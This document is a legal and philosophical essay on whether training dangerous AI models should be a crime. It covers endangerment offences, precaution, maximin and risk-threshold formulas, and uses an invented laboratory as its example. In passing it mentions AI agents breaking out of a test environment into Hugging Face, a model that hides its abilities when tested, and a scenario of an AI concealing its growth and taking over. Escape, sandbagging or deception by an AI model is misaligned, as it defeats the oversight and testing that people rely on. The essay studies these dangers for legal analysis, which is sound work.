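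Treating risk as harm also creates a problem of double counting. A man who breaks his leg was at risk of breaking it beforehand, so he seems to have suffered two harms, or an endless series of them as the risk grew. Placani answers that the injury absorbs the risks that led to it. But when no injury follows, the risks still count as harms. If the directors' training run exposed everyone alive to a small risk, it harmed eight billion people in a way none of them could ever detect.

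Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, objects to one common meaning of risk, which is how often harm follows in similar cases. He argues that if crimes require harm, imposing a risk in this sense should not be a crime. There is no such frequency for escaped AI models.

Bowen seems to have the stronger argument about harm, but his conclusion does not help the directors much. The housemate deserves punishment whether or not the sleeper was worse off, so a wrong that causes no harm can be serious enough for criminal law. Supporters of an AI offence therefore need to explain what makes the conduct wrong.

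### What is wrong with endangering people

*Criminalizing Endangerment* (Duff 2005) distinguishes endangering people from attacking them. An attacker who hurts nobody has failed, whereas a person who merely endangers others may be relieved when nothing happens, because the harm was a side effect and not the aim. For Duff, the wrong in culpable endangerment is indifference, which people show when they take a risk with others' safety or fail to take proper precautions. On this view, the directors' wrong was complete when they read the memo and let the training continue, whatever the model did later.

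According to Simons's review of *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan believe that luck in whether harm results should not affect an offender's punishment. Existing law punishes offenders more when harm results. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, recklessly killing someone carries up to ten years in prison and recklessly endangering someone carries up to one.

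Indifference doesn't explain why it is wrong for a developer to break a rule when it knows that its model is safe. Duff and Marshall argue that when a legislature sets a speed limit or a licensing requirement to prevent harm, citizens owe it to each other to obey, provided the rule is well designed and not too burdensome. Breaking the rule is then a wrong that the state may punish. A driver who is safe above the alcohol limit has committed only this wrong, so a court should not sentence her as if she had endangered someone. Germany similarly punishes driving while unfit through drink with up to one year in prison, or up to five if the driver thereby endangers another person.

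This reasoning supports making it an offence, with a modest penalty, to train a large model without a licence. It gives much weaker support to the sentence of up to 20 years that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow for training a harmless model with more than 10^25 operations during the pause. Duff and Marshall also claim only that there is a good reason to make such breaches criminal, and another way of dealing with them may still be better.

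Douglas Husak, an American philosopher who believes that criminal law has grown far too large, proposed stricter limits on offences of risk in his book *Overcriminalization*. The risk must be substantial, the law must reduce it, and the harm risked must be one that the state could punish people for causing directly. The offender must also be at fault in relation to that harm. Duff and Marshall report that, for rules such as the alcohol limit, Husak also discusses requiring that more than half of the people who break the rule cause harm or create an unjustified risk.

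A compute threshold could easily fail that majority test. If companies carried out 200 training runs above the threshold and only three were dangerous, the threshold would wrongly cover the other 197. But a fixed majority test doesn't account for how serious the harm could be. If one of those three runs could kill millions of people, Feinberg's rule would justify restricting all 200, at least until someone could tell which were dangerous.

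### Reckless endangerment

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it an offence to recklessly engage in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Many states have adopted some version of it. The section doesn't list forbidden activities, so training a model could qualify. The Code also defines "person" to include a corporation where relevant, so in principle a prosecutor could charge the laboratory as well as its directors.

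The prosecutor would not have to name a victim. According to Duff and Marshall, the official commentary covers cases where someone might have been in danger, such as when a driver takes a blind corner on the wrong side of an empty road. Some states are stricter. In *State v. Payne* (1999), the Tennessee Supreme Court required proof that a person or class of persons was in a "zone of danger" and held that a general risk to the public was not enough. A Tennessee prosecutor would have to argue that the zone was the whole world, which is close to the general risk the court rejected.

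A bigger obstacle would be that Tennessee and Texas both require "imminent" danger. A defence lawyer would point out that the invented AI model, had it escaped, would still have had to find computers to run on, obtain money or equipment, and do something lethal. That might have taken months and might have depended on people helping it. The Model Penal Code's version of the offence does not mention imminence, so the case would be easier to prosecute in a state that copied it exactly.

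The danger must also involve death or serious injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did not obviously put anyone's life at risk. A prosecutor could use such an incident to show that AI agents can escape from a test environment, but would still need evidence that an escape could kill or seriously injure someone.

Courts also disagree about how real the danger has to be. In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), a Pennsylvania appeal court held that a man who pointed an unloaded gun at police officers was not guilty of reckless endangerment, because frightening people is different from endangering them. By that reasoning, the laboratory would not be guilty of reckless endangerment if its model could not have escaped, however alarming the model looked. Maine's statute on aggravated reckless conduct explicitly requires conduct that "in fact creates a substantial risk" of serious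 injury, as well as terroristic intent.

A prosecutor who proved some danger would still have to show that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. Robinson, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, criticises codes based on the Model Penal Code because they define when a person is reckless but not which risks the law prohibits. Jurors can fill that gap from experience in traffic cases, but they have no experience of training runs. The directors could also fairly say that nobody had told them in advance how much risk was too much.

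### Causing or risking a catastrophe

Section 220.2 of the model code looks more suitable because it deals with disasters. It punishes anyone who causes a catastrophe by fire, flood, poison gas, radioactive material or similar means, and it includes a lesser offence of recklessly risking one. The model code makes the lesser offence a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison. Pennsylvania's version, which FindLaw reproduces, makes it a third-degree felony, punishable by up to seven years.

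In Pennsylvania, people can be convicted of risking a disaster even if none occurs. ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985) summarises the case of defendants who discharged large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. The court upheld their convictions because creating the risk was enough, and it made no difference that the government later contained the waste. By the same reasoning, if a laboratory recklessly let a dangerous model escape, it would not be excused because a cloud company shut the model down an hour later.

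The main difficulty is that the list of dangerous means names physical forces and substances, and software is neither. Pennsylvania's list ends with "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage", and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1985) quoted those words as part of the list that applies to risking a catastrophe. A prosecutor could argue that a model able to attack power stations is such a means. The defence would reply that, under traditional rules of interpretation, general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind as the items before them, and courts should resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

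That argument is harder to make in other states. Maine Legislature's *Causing a catastrophe* lists the ways someone can commit the offence, ending with any other "force or substance" that is dangerous to human life and difficult to confine. An escaped model might be very difficult to confine, but a court would have to stretch ordinary language to call it a force or a substance. The court could apply the offence more easily if the model had helped someone release a virus, because Maine's list includes viruses.

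The defence could also argue that the directors never employed the dangerous means, because they were still building the model and had not used it. *Commonwealth v. Karetny* (2005) might help the prosecution. The operators of a nightclub on a Philadelphia pier had kept it open despite warnings about the structure, and in 2000 the pier collapsed and killed three women. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed a charge of risking a catastrophe to go ahead, although the men had set off no explosion and released no gas. Like the directors, they had received a warning and carried on, but their prosecutors had the pier's collapse as evidence that the danger was real.

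### Health and safety law in Britain

A British prosecutor would have a better chance with section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people they don't employ to health or safety risks. The offence is not limited to a list of dangerous means, the risk need not be imminent, and the prosecutor does not have to identify a victim or prove recklessness.

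The Act also covers risks that never cause harm. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the London museum's cooling system. The museum argued that the prosecution had to show that the bacteria had reached the outside air, where a passer-by could have inhaled them. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because "risk" in the Act means the possibility of danger. The bacteria are similar to the invented laboratory's model, which could perhaps have got out but did not.

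Once the prosecution has proved a risk, the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Under *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The laboratory would therefore have to justify not pausing, which could be difficult with the head of research's memo in evidence. A court can fine the company without limit. It can also send directors to prison for up to two years if the offence happened with their consent or through their neglect.

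The prosecution could still fail to prove that the risk was material. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that the Act covers only material risks that a reasonable person would recognise and guard against, not trivial or fanciful ones. The laboratory could dismiss the danger from an escaped model as science fiction, whereas Legionnaires' disease had killed people before the museum's case. The duty also falls mainly on employers, so it would not cover a student who fine-tunes a dangerous model at home.

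Duff wrote in 2005 that English law punished endangerment only in specific forms. Section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 has since come closer to a general offence. Under it, a person commits a crime by intentionally or recklessly creating a risk of serious harm to the public without a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Prosecutors have used the section mainly against disruptive protesters, but nothing in its wording excludes software developers, and "serious harm" includes damage to property. The directors could probably avoid conviction only by arguing that there was no such risk, that they were unaware of it, or that they had a reasonable excuse.

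### Expected deaths

Two hypothetical people each take a risk without anyone's consent. One exposes a single stranger to a 1 in 100 chance of death. The other trains a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying the probability by the number of people gives the expected deaths, the average number of deaths if the same situation occurred many times. The first risk amounts to 0.01 expected deaths and the second to 800,000, which is 80 million times as many.

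The model looks far graver for two other reasons. Survivors of an ordinary disaster can rebuild and make better laws, but nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. The calculation also leaves out the people who would otherwise have been born later.

Comparing the risks person by person gives a different ranking. The stranger faces a risk of 1 in 100, while each person threatened by the model faces a risk of 1 in 10,000, slightly less than an average American's chance of dying on the roads in a year. The stranger therefore has a stronger complaint against the other risk-taker than anyone has against the developer. Somebody who thinks the number of people endangered matters will find this unconvincing, because the same reasoning makes it worse to expose one person to a risk of 1 in 100 than to expose everyone in a city to a risk of 1 in 200.

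A more serious problem is that the expected number of deaths depends on a probability nobody has measured. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths fall from 800,000 to 800. An expert who estimates 1 in 10,000 for an unprecedented event may have no evidence that favors it over 1 in 10 million, and the true chance could equally be higher than the estimate.

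The calculation also has no natural stopping point, as these figures show:

| Risk | People exposed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 6 (one round of Russian roulette) | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 billion | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 billion | 8 |
| 1 in 800 billion | 8 billion | 0.01 |

If the law treated every risk above 0.01 expected deaths as a crime, it would forbid anything with more than a 1 in 800 billion chance of ending humanity. By this measure, a 1 in a billion chance of the same outcome would be 48 times worse than a round of Russian roulette. People can invent a story with odds like these about almost any new technology, including a vaccine or a particle accelerator. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which a stranger without a weapon persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous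 reward that he is extremely unlikely to deliver.

The calculation also leaves out benefits. Suppose that the model, if it works safely, would speed up medical research and save a million lives. On average, going ahead would then save 200,000 more people than it would kill. But suppose the developer could first pause for six months of containment work, which would reduce the risk to 1 in 100,000 and delay research that would have saved 50,000 people. The pause would prevent 720,000 expected deaths and lead to 50,000 others. The benefits may therefore justify building the model but not skipping the precautions.

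Expected deaths are most useful for comparing precautions, because the same uncertain probability applies to each option. They also give a legislature a strong reason to regulate against unlikely disasters. But they are a poor way to define a crime, because a small change in a number no one can verify would decide whether a person was guilty.

### What a jury would have to be sure of

In an endangerment trial, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk existed, but not that harm would have followed. In the roulette case, a jury that knows the revolver had one bullet in six chambers can be certain that the housemate created a 1 in 6 risk. It can convict even though the gun was much more likely not to fire.

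Experts disagree about the size of the risk from AI research. Suppose that an offence requires a risk of at least 1 in 10,000. One expert testifies that a laboratory's training run carried a risk of 1 in 100, another says 1 in a million, and a juror finds them equally credible. The average of the two figures is about 1 in 200, which is 50 times the threshold, and a regulator could reasonably order a halt on that basis. But the juror has to acquit, because she thinks there is an even chance that the second expert is right and the risk was far below the threshold.

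The juror could convict if the legislature instead defined risk by the evidence the directors had at the time. The risk could then be 1 in 200, because that is the best estimate from the available evidence. This definition makes the offence much easier to prove, but a developer could also go to prison over a model that later turned out to be incapable of hurting anyone.

Westen (2011), in *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law*, raises a more basic difficulty, which is that by the time of a trial, everyone knows the harm did not happen. Suppose someone aims a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger, but the hammer falls on an empty chamber. That shot could never have killed, so it is unclear in what sense there was a 1 in 6 risk apart from what people believed. Westen argues that probability cannot explain most endangerment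 offences that require a real danger. He proposes a counterfactual test based on what could have happened instead. Under this test, the sleeper was in danger because one turn of the cylinder would have put the bullet under the hammer.

Prosecutors could apply a similar test to the laboratory by asking how different the facts would have had to be for the model to escape. A small change would have been enough if the model was contained only because an engineer happened to close a network connection that morning. The facts would have had to be very different if the model ran on computers with no outside connection.

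Investigators could also run the same model again, which is impossible with a human suspect. They could place a copy in a sealed replica of the laboratory's network and repeat the final week of training a thousand times. If the model broke out of the replica in 30 runs, the jury would have a measured escape rate of 3 per cent. The defence could object that the replica was inaccurate, and the prosecution could object that a model which hides its abilities may behave better when it detects a test.

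Even with a reliable escape rate, the overall risk also depends on what an escaped model would do. If the model had a 3 per cent chance of escaping, and an escaped model had a 1 in 300 chance of killing a large number of people, the overall risk would be 1 in 10,000. Investigators can measure the chance of escape, but the chance of mass deaths after an escape would still rest on expert opinion. A legislature could avoid that problem by making it a crime to recklessly risk the escape of a model with specified dangerous abilities. The jury would then have to assess only the chance of escape and the model's abilities, both of which experts can test.

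## Precaution when nobody can state the probability

Investigators can measure how often a finished model breaks out of a copy of its laboratory's network. A legislature deciding whether companies may build more powerful models cannot test them this way because they do not exist yet. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chance of each outcome, from uncertainty, where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples of uncertainty. In *We simply do not know*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that some people also see the danger of an AI catastrophe as a case of uncertainty.

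The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify restriction before the evidence of that harm is conclusive. Governments have applied it mostly to the environment and public health, usually through permits, safety limits and product bans. Using it to justify prison sentences needs further argument.

### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions

In 1992, a United Nations conference adopted the Rio Declaration, which contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) thinks no reasonable person could object to this, and he suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence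 might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls. His scale stops there, but a criminal penalty would presumably need evidence at least as strong.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that the Rio text only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, whereas the Wingspread text calls for precautions and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The law professor Richard Stewart has described a still stronger "prohibitory" version, under which the state bans any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk. Few AI developers could show that about a powerful new model, because they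 would have to rule out abilities that nobody has thought of testing for.

Sunstein has also proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which Arbel and colleagues quote in their argument for regulating AI. It applies only to potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. It would cover a model that might escape and kill people, but leave biased recruitment software to ordinary law. A government that adopts it still needs a way to choose between options without probabilities.

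### Choosing the least bad worst case

A decision-maker following the maximin rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. The rule favors the first because 6 is more than 5, even though this means giving up a chance of 15 to avoid the risk of getting 5 instead of 6. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, although he finds it attractive under certain conditions.

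The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out such conditions in 2006, building on the work of John Rawls. He would apply maximin only if:

- nobody can know the probabilities, or people can estimate them only very insecurely
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes are realistic

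Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two offers. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second offer, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

The directors of the invented laboratory faced a similar choice, since a pause would have delayed them by only some months. A permanent ban on superintelligence differs because many people care a great deal about what they would lose. *We simply do not know* objects to applying maximin to AI because eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Arbel and colleagues answer that human existence is already extremely valuable, that people will keep innovating without superhuman AI, and that later generations can still choose to speed up. But speeding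 up later would not help a patient who needed a cure that a faster programme might have found in time.

Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic brings back some of the difficulty that maximin was meant to avoid. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle, reports that scholars on all sides accept this requirement, but someone still has to decide which threats are realistic. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced this problem in a 1978 case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. It held that demanding absolute safety would rule out licensing almost any technology, and that citizens must accept the risks that remain once practical reason has excluded the rest. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that an escape is realistic, but it is much weaker evidence that human extinction is.

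Past applications of maximin are also a reason to be cautious about using it. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it, and the political theorist Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, denies that any single rule can capture what people mean by precaution.

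### From precaution to a criminal offence

In *Arrival of Singularity and Role of Criminal Law* (2021), Osamu Magata, a law professor at Chuo University in Japan, argues for criminal prohibition on precautionary grounds. He describes a future in which an AI with human-level ability conceals how fast it is improving, becomes far more capable than people, and destroys or enslaves them. He accepts that this future is only a possibility, but argues that the optimistic one is too, and that it would be irresponsible to bet humanity on it. He expects competing researchers to continue despite voluntary guidelines, so he wants a criminal law that binds them.

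Magata argues that existing offences would come too late. Prosecuting a result offence would be useless after humanity had been destroyed. A charge of attempt requires a specific danger to something the law protects, and a charge of preparation requires an intention to bring about the harm, which AI researchers do not have. He therefore proposes new offences to protect "the autonomous existence of humankind". One would punish developing human-level AI without an appropriate program to prevent hostility towards people, and another would punish developing it without an appropriate safety system. Both would apply before anyone had built such an AI, because he believes controlling it becomes difficult afterwards. He also suggests penalties for failing to report research, in case a ban drives some of it underground.

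Nobody yet knows how to write a program that reliably stops a superhuman system from becoming hostile. A duty to include one would therefore amount to a ban, and a researcher could go to prison for omitting a program that does not exist. Magata recognises part of this problem and warns that the offence will remain ambiguous until the law specifies which safeguards it requires.

Magata also acknowledges that precaution conflicts with the principle of proportionality. That principle requires a new criminal law to be a suitable means to its end, the punishment to be necessary, and the benefits and burdens to balance. To show that the means is suitable, lawmakers have to confirm "with considerable certainty" that the conduct is harmful. They cannot do so when experts disagree about whether AI research will lead to catastrophe. Magata asks whether the law could allow an exception when the possible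 harm is immeasurable, but leaves the question open. Such an exception would be hard to limit, because it would drop the evidence requirement in the cases with the weakest evidence.

The same conflict arises over how severe the punishment should be. Magata writes that a remote and abstract danger supports a light penalty, while the importance of humanity's survival supports one heavy enough to frighten people into obeying. He does not settle that question either.

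Arbel and colleagues have similar fears but go no further than regulation. They think maximin is appropriate for AI because its future is uncertain and hundreds of experts warn of catastrophe. They recommend that companies obtain approval before developing and deploying systems, and they want more safety research, civil lawsuits and international agreements. Although they write that their aim "is not to ban AI research and development", they think attempts to build self-improving or highly autonomous AI are well suited to "precautionary regulation or prohibition". Their argument supports forbidding some projects, but a government could do that by refusing a licence. Magata would also punish the people who do the work. His case for this rests on the claim that softer rules would fail, for which he gives little evidence.

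### A threshold for prohibition

A simple calculation shows how small a probability could justify a ban. Let *p* be the probability that a type of work is dangerous. Let *B* be what society loses by forbidding work that is safe, and *L* what it loses by permitting work that is dangerous. The average cost of forbidding the work is (1 − *p*) × *B*, because the ban wastes something only if the work was safe. The average cost of permitting it is *p* × *L*. Forbidding is the cheaper choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which rearranges to:

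***p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)**

If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefits of safe work, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A criminal ban can have the additional cost of punishing people whose work was safe. If that cost equals *B*, forbidding safe work costs 2*B* in total and the threshold rises to 2 in 1,002, or about 0.2 per cent. For other ratios the thresholds are:

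| *L* compared with *B* | Threshold for a ban | Threshold with an added cost of *B* for punishing safe work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 100 times | 0.99% | 1.96% |
| 1,000 times | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |

The harm done by punishment barely changes the result when the possible catastrophe is very large. Even if the harm of imprisoning people for safe work were ten times *B*, the threshold in the third row would rise only to about 1.1 per cent. This harm would be smaller if most developers obeyed the ban, since the state would have few people to punish.

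But if a ban covers work with a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous, on average 998 of every 1,000 projects it covers are safe. Developers stopped by a regulator lose only a project, but if courts imprison them instead, the people behind 998 harmless projects are punished for every two dangerous ones. The formula counts this as one more harm to add up, whereas someone who believes that punishment must be deserved will not accept that enough benefit to others can justify it.

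A government can sometimes use the formula without an exact probability. Sunstein describes a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worthwhile wherever in that range the true figure lies. Similarly, if every credible expert put *p* between 1 and 20 per cent, all their estimates would exceed a threshold of 0.2 per cent and support a ban. If their estimates ran from 0.001 to 20 per cent, the government could not use the formula to decide, because the threshold would fall within that range.

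One old suggestion is to treat all outcomes as equally likely when nothing is known about them. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary. With AI, for example, the probabilities would depend on how the outcomes are listed. Listing them as "safe" and "dangerous" gives a 50 per cent chance of danger, while listing them as "safe", "escapes but does little damage" and "kills many people" gives a one in three chance of mass death, with no new information.

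People dispute the probability of a disaster (*p*), the loss it would cause (*L*) and the benefit that a ban would give up (*B*). Suppose an optimist puts *p* at 0.01 per cent and *L* at 100 times *B*, while a pessimist puts *p* at 10 per cent and *L* at 100,000 times *B*. A ban then loses about 100 times as much as it saves on the optimist's figures, but saves about 11,000 times as much as it loses on the pessimist's. The loss from a ban is no easier to estimate than the loss from a disaster. If a safe model would have led to cures that saved 10 million lives, losing *B* is itself a catastrophe, and the deaths of all 8 billion people alive would be only 800 times as bad. People who also count everyone who might be born later can make *L* so large that almost any probability justifies a ban.

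The formula also compares a ban only with no restriction, so it can favour a ban even if licensing would remove most of the danger with much smaller drawbacks.

A government that gave up on *p* could apply maximin to the same losses. Forbidding the work loses at most *B* and permitting it loses at most *L*, so maximin favours a ban whenever *L* is larger, however unlikely the danger. The answer changes if the ban might fail because a developer in another country builds the model anyway. With *B* set at 1 and *L* at 1,000, the losses are:

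| | Work is safe | Work is dangerous and the ban prevents disaster | Work is dangerous and disaster comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbid** | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Permit** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The worst case is now 1,000 under either choice, so maximin ranks them equally. If enforcing the ban costs anything, its worst case becomes slightly worse, and maximin recommends permitting the work. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the best choice available in the same circumstances. Even with a small enforcement cost, banning the work could turn out at most little more than 1 worse than permitting it, while permitting it could turn out almost 1,000 worse than banning it, so this rule favours the ban. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the two rules also give different recommendations in an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, about whether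 to treat a dying lake with a chemical that harms animals and may not save it.

The choice of rule can therefore matter as much as the facts. Earlier work had shown that some precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other standards of good decision-making. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Rush Stewart extends those results to cases where the probabilities are unknown.

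### Danger on both sides, and learning from mistakes

Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Permitting a new AI system risks a disaster, and forbidding it risks losing a medicine the system would have discovered. If a possible harm is enough to rule out a choice, the government is allowed to do neither. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. Most people can picture a rogue AI from films, but few think about a patient who dies because nobody invented a drug.

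The objection is weaker against the catastrophe-only version, which disregards ordinary losses on both sides. It regains its strength if a ban could itself lead to catastrophe, for instance by leaving the world without an AI that could have stopped an exceptionally lethal pandemic. Arbel and colleagues reply that a government could relax its rules in such an emergency. They recognise that there might not be time, but do not think such a remote possibility justifies having no regulation. Sunstein himself agrees that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, even though the expected number of deaths is only one.

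The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that precaution demands "trial without error". In passages quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, he argued that people who must know the result of an action beforehand can never act, and that making experiments more expensive leaves existing hazards in place because nobody discovers how to reduce them. Thierer (2023) applies this argument to AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, citing nuclear power and advanced aviation as technologies in which regulation prevented people from learning through practice.

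The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this view, since the industry learned something about its agents from an error that killed nobody. A law that stopped all such testing might have left the weakness undiscovered until agents were more capable. But people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and have a chance to correct it. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance, and Thierer accepts that precaution may be needed for specific AI applications with serious risks. Their argument is therefore stronger against a broad ban that covers small, reversible experiments than against a restriction on a single training run whose failure nobody could undo. This distinction is useful only if lawmakers can tell the two apart.

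### What uncertainty does to a criminal trial

Punishment also requires a proven danger, fair notice of what the law forbids, and some reason to think that milder measures would fail. Uncertainty makes all three harder to provide. It creates the difficulties of proof and definition described earlier, and a state that cannot estimate the danger will also struggle to show that licensing would not reduce it enough.

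The burden of proof in the strong version is a particular problem for criminal law. Reason quotes a Hawaii bill that would apply the precautionary principle to AI and require developers to give "affirmative proof of safety". A regulator can apply that rule by withholding approval until the applicant shows that the product is safe, but a criminal court would have to convict defendants unless they proved that their models were harmless. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted presumptions against a defendant within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. A presumption that all large models are dangerous, with 20 years in prison for anyone unable to rebut it, would be very hard to fit within those limits.

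Courts have nevertheless convicted people when the science was incomplete, as three European trials show.

In late 1980, a German manufacturer of leather spray began receiving reports that customers had coughs, fever and fluid in the lungs. Its scientists could not find a harmful ingredient. In May 1981 the managers decided to put warnings on the cans rather than recall them, and more people fell ill. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions of managers for causing bodily injury. The prosecution had to prove that the spray had caused the illnesses, but it did not have to identify the harmful substance or explain how it worked, provided the trial court had ruled out other causes. The managers had a duty to recall the cans once there were serious grounds for suspicion, even though nobody yet had a scientific explanation.

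A prosecutor could use this reasoning after an AI accident. Engineers often cannot explain why a neural network did something, but logs may show that the model did it without human involvement. But the reasoning would not apply to the invented laboratory's directors. Like the managers, they received a warning, but the managers were guilty because people were then injured and the prosecution could trace those injuries to the product.

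In 1981, traders in Spain sold industrial rapeseed oil as cooking oil, although it had been mixed with aniline, a toxic chemical, to keep it out of food. More than 300 people died and about 20,000 fell ill. Scientists never identified the compound responsible or reproduced the disease in animals. In 1992 the Spanish Supreme Court still accepted that the oil was the cause, because cases of the disease closely followed its sale and the evidence weighed against other explanations, including one that blamed pesticide on tomatoes. The court required good evidence linking the oil to the disease, but it did not require a known mechanism.

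Epidemiologists could find that connection because they could compare the thousands of people who had eaten the oil with people who had not. An AI catastrophe might happen only once and leave no unaffected group for comparison, and a training run that hurts nobody provides no cases to study. The traders had also sold the oil as food when the authorities had admitted it only for industrial use, so they could not complain that the law was unclear.

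In March 2009, after months of tremors, a commission of experts met in the Italian city of L'Aquila to assess the danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a civil protection official to six years in prison each for manslaughter over their advice. It found that they had assessed the risk superficially and helped to reassure residents, some of whom stayed indoors on the night of the earthquake instead of sleeping outside as they usually did after a tremor. The court did not blame them for failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody could have done.

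An appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014, and Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals a year later. The appeal judges assessed the scientists' work by what seismologists knew at the time and did not hold them responsible for the official's public reassurances. He had told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. His conviction stood, with the sentence reduced to two years, because relatives gave evidence linking his reassurances to particular victims' decisions.

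The acquittals of the L'Aquila scientists offer some reassurance to an AI researcher whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong. They would help a laboratory's directors less, because the scientists had only assessed a natural danger, whereas the directors would be creating the danger they assessed. The official's conviction depended on the deaths of named people. All three courts were tracing the cause of a known harm, so none had to decide how likely a harm that never occurred had been.

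### Leaving the uncertainty to the legislature

A legislature can spare the courts from judging the risk by creating an abstract offence, such as training a model above a published limit without permission. Lawmakers then decide under uncertainty whether to take the risk, so the court has to decide only whether the accused broke the rule. This is the most persuasive reply to the objections about proof and fair notice.

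Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the criminal prohibition of cannabis in 1994, although experts disagreed about how harmful the drug was and whether punishment reduced its use. The court held that the legislature could choose its approach while these questions remained open, but it also required prosecutors, as a rule, not to pursue people with small amounts for occasional personal use. An AI law could similarly exempt small experiments that pose no danger to others.

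German scholars use the term *Risikostrafrecht*, or risk criminal law, for offences created to control technological and social dangers. Many are offences of abstract endangerment, which punish conduct without proof that it endangered anyone in the particular case. The idea draws on *Risk Society* (1986), in which the sociologist Ulrich Beck described societies preoccupied with dangers that their own industry produces. Cornelius Prittwitz and Winfried Hassemer, criminal lawyers in Frankfurt, criticised this development in the late 1980s and 1990s. They argued that criminal law is designed to hold an individual responsible for a wrong and works badly for managing large-scale risks. Hassemer warned that such offences can be largely symbolic, since they reassure the public without much enforcement. He proposed a separate "intervention law", with fewer procedural protections than criminal law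 and milder sanctions.

By contrast, Günter Stratenwerth, who taught criminal law in Basel, argued in 1993 that criminal law could not address threats to the conditions of life for future generations if it protected only identifiable people and their property. He was willing to punish conduct that endangers the future even where nobody can identify a victim. Protecting Magata's "autonomous existence of humankind" would fit well within that approach. But Stratenwerth's argument justifies protecting future people from conduct known to threaten them, and with AI, people disagree about which conduct threatens them.

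In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state's duty to protect people includes acting before they are hurt. They add that the state must treat those it restrains as responsible agents who may still decide not to do wrong, and that preventive laws need limits as strict as those on other uses of state force. Magata cites an earlier article of theirs to support keeping the forbidden conduct as narrow as possible. Respecting the ability of the laboratory's directors to choose could mean ordering them to pause and prosecuting only if they refused.

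Even a clear rule leaves open how to punish people who break it. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution, measures should be proportionate and open to review as the science improves. If a government learns that the danger was imaginary, it can lift a ban and repay a fine, but it cannot give back years spent in prison.

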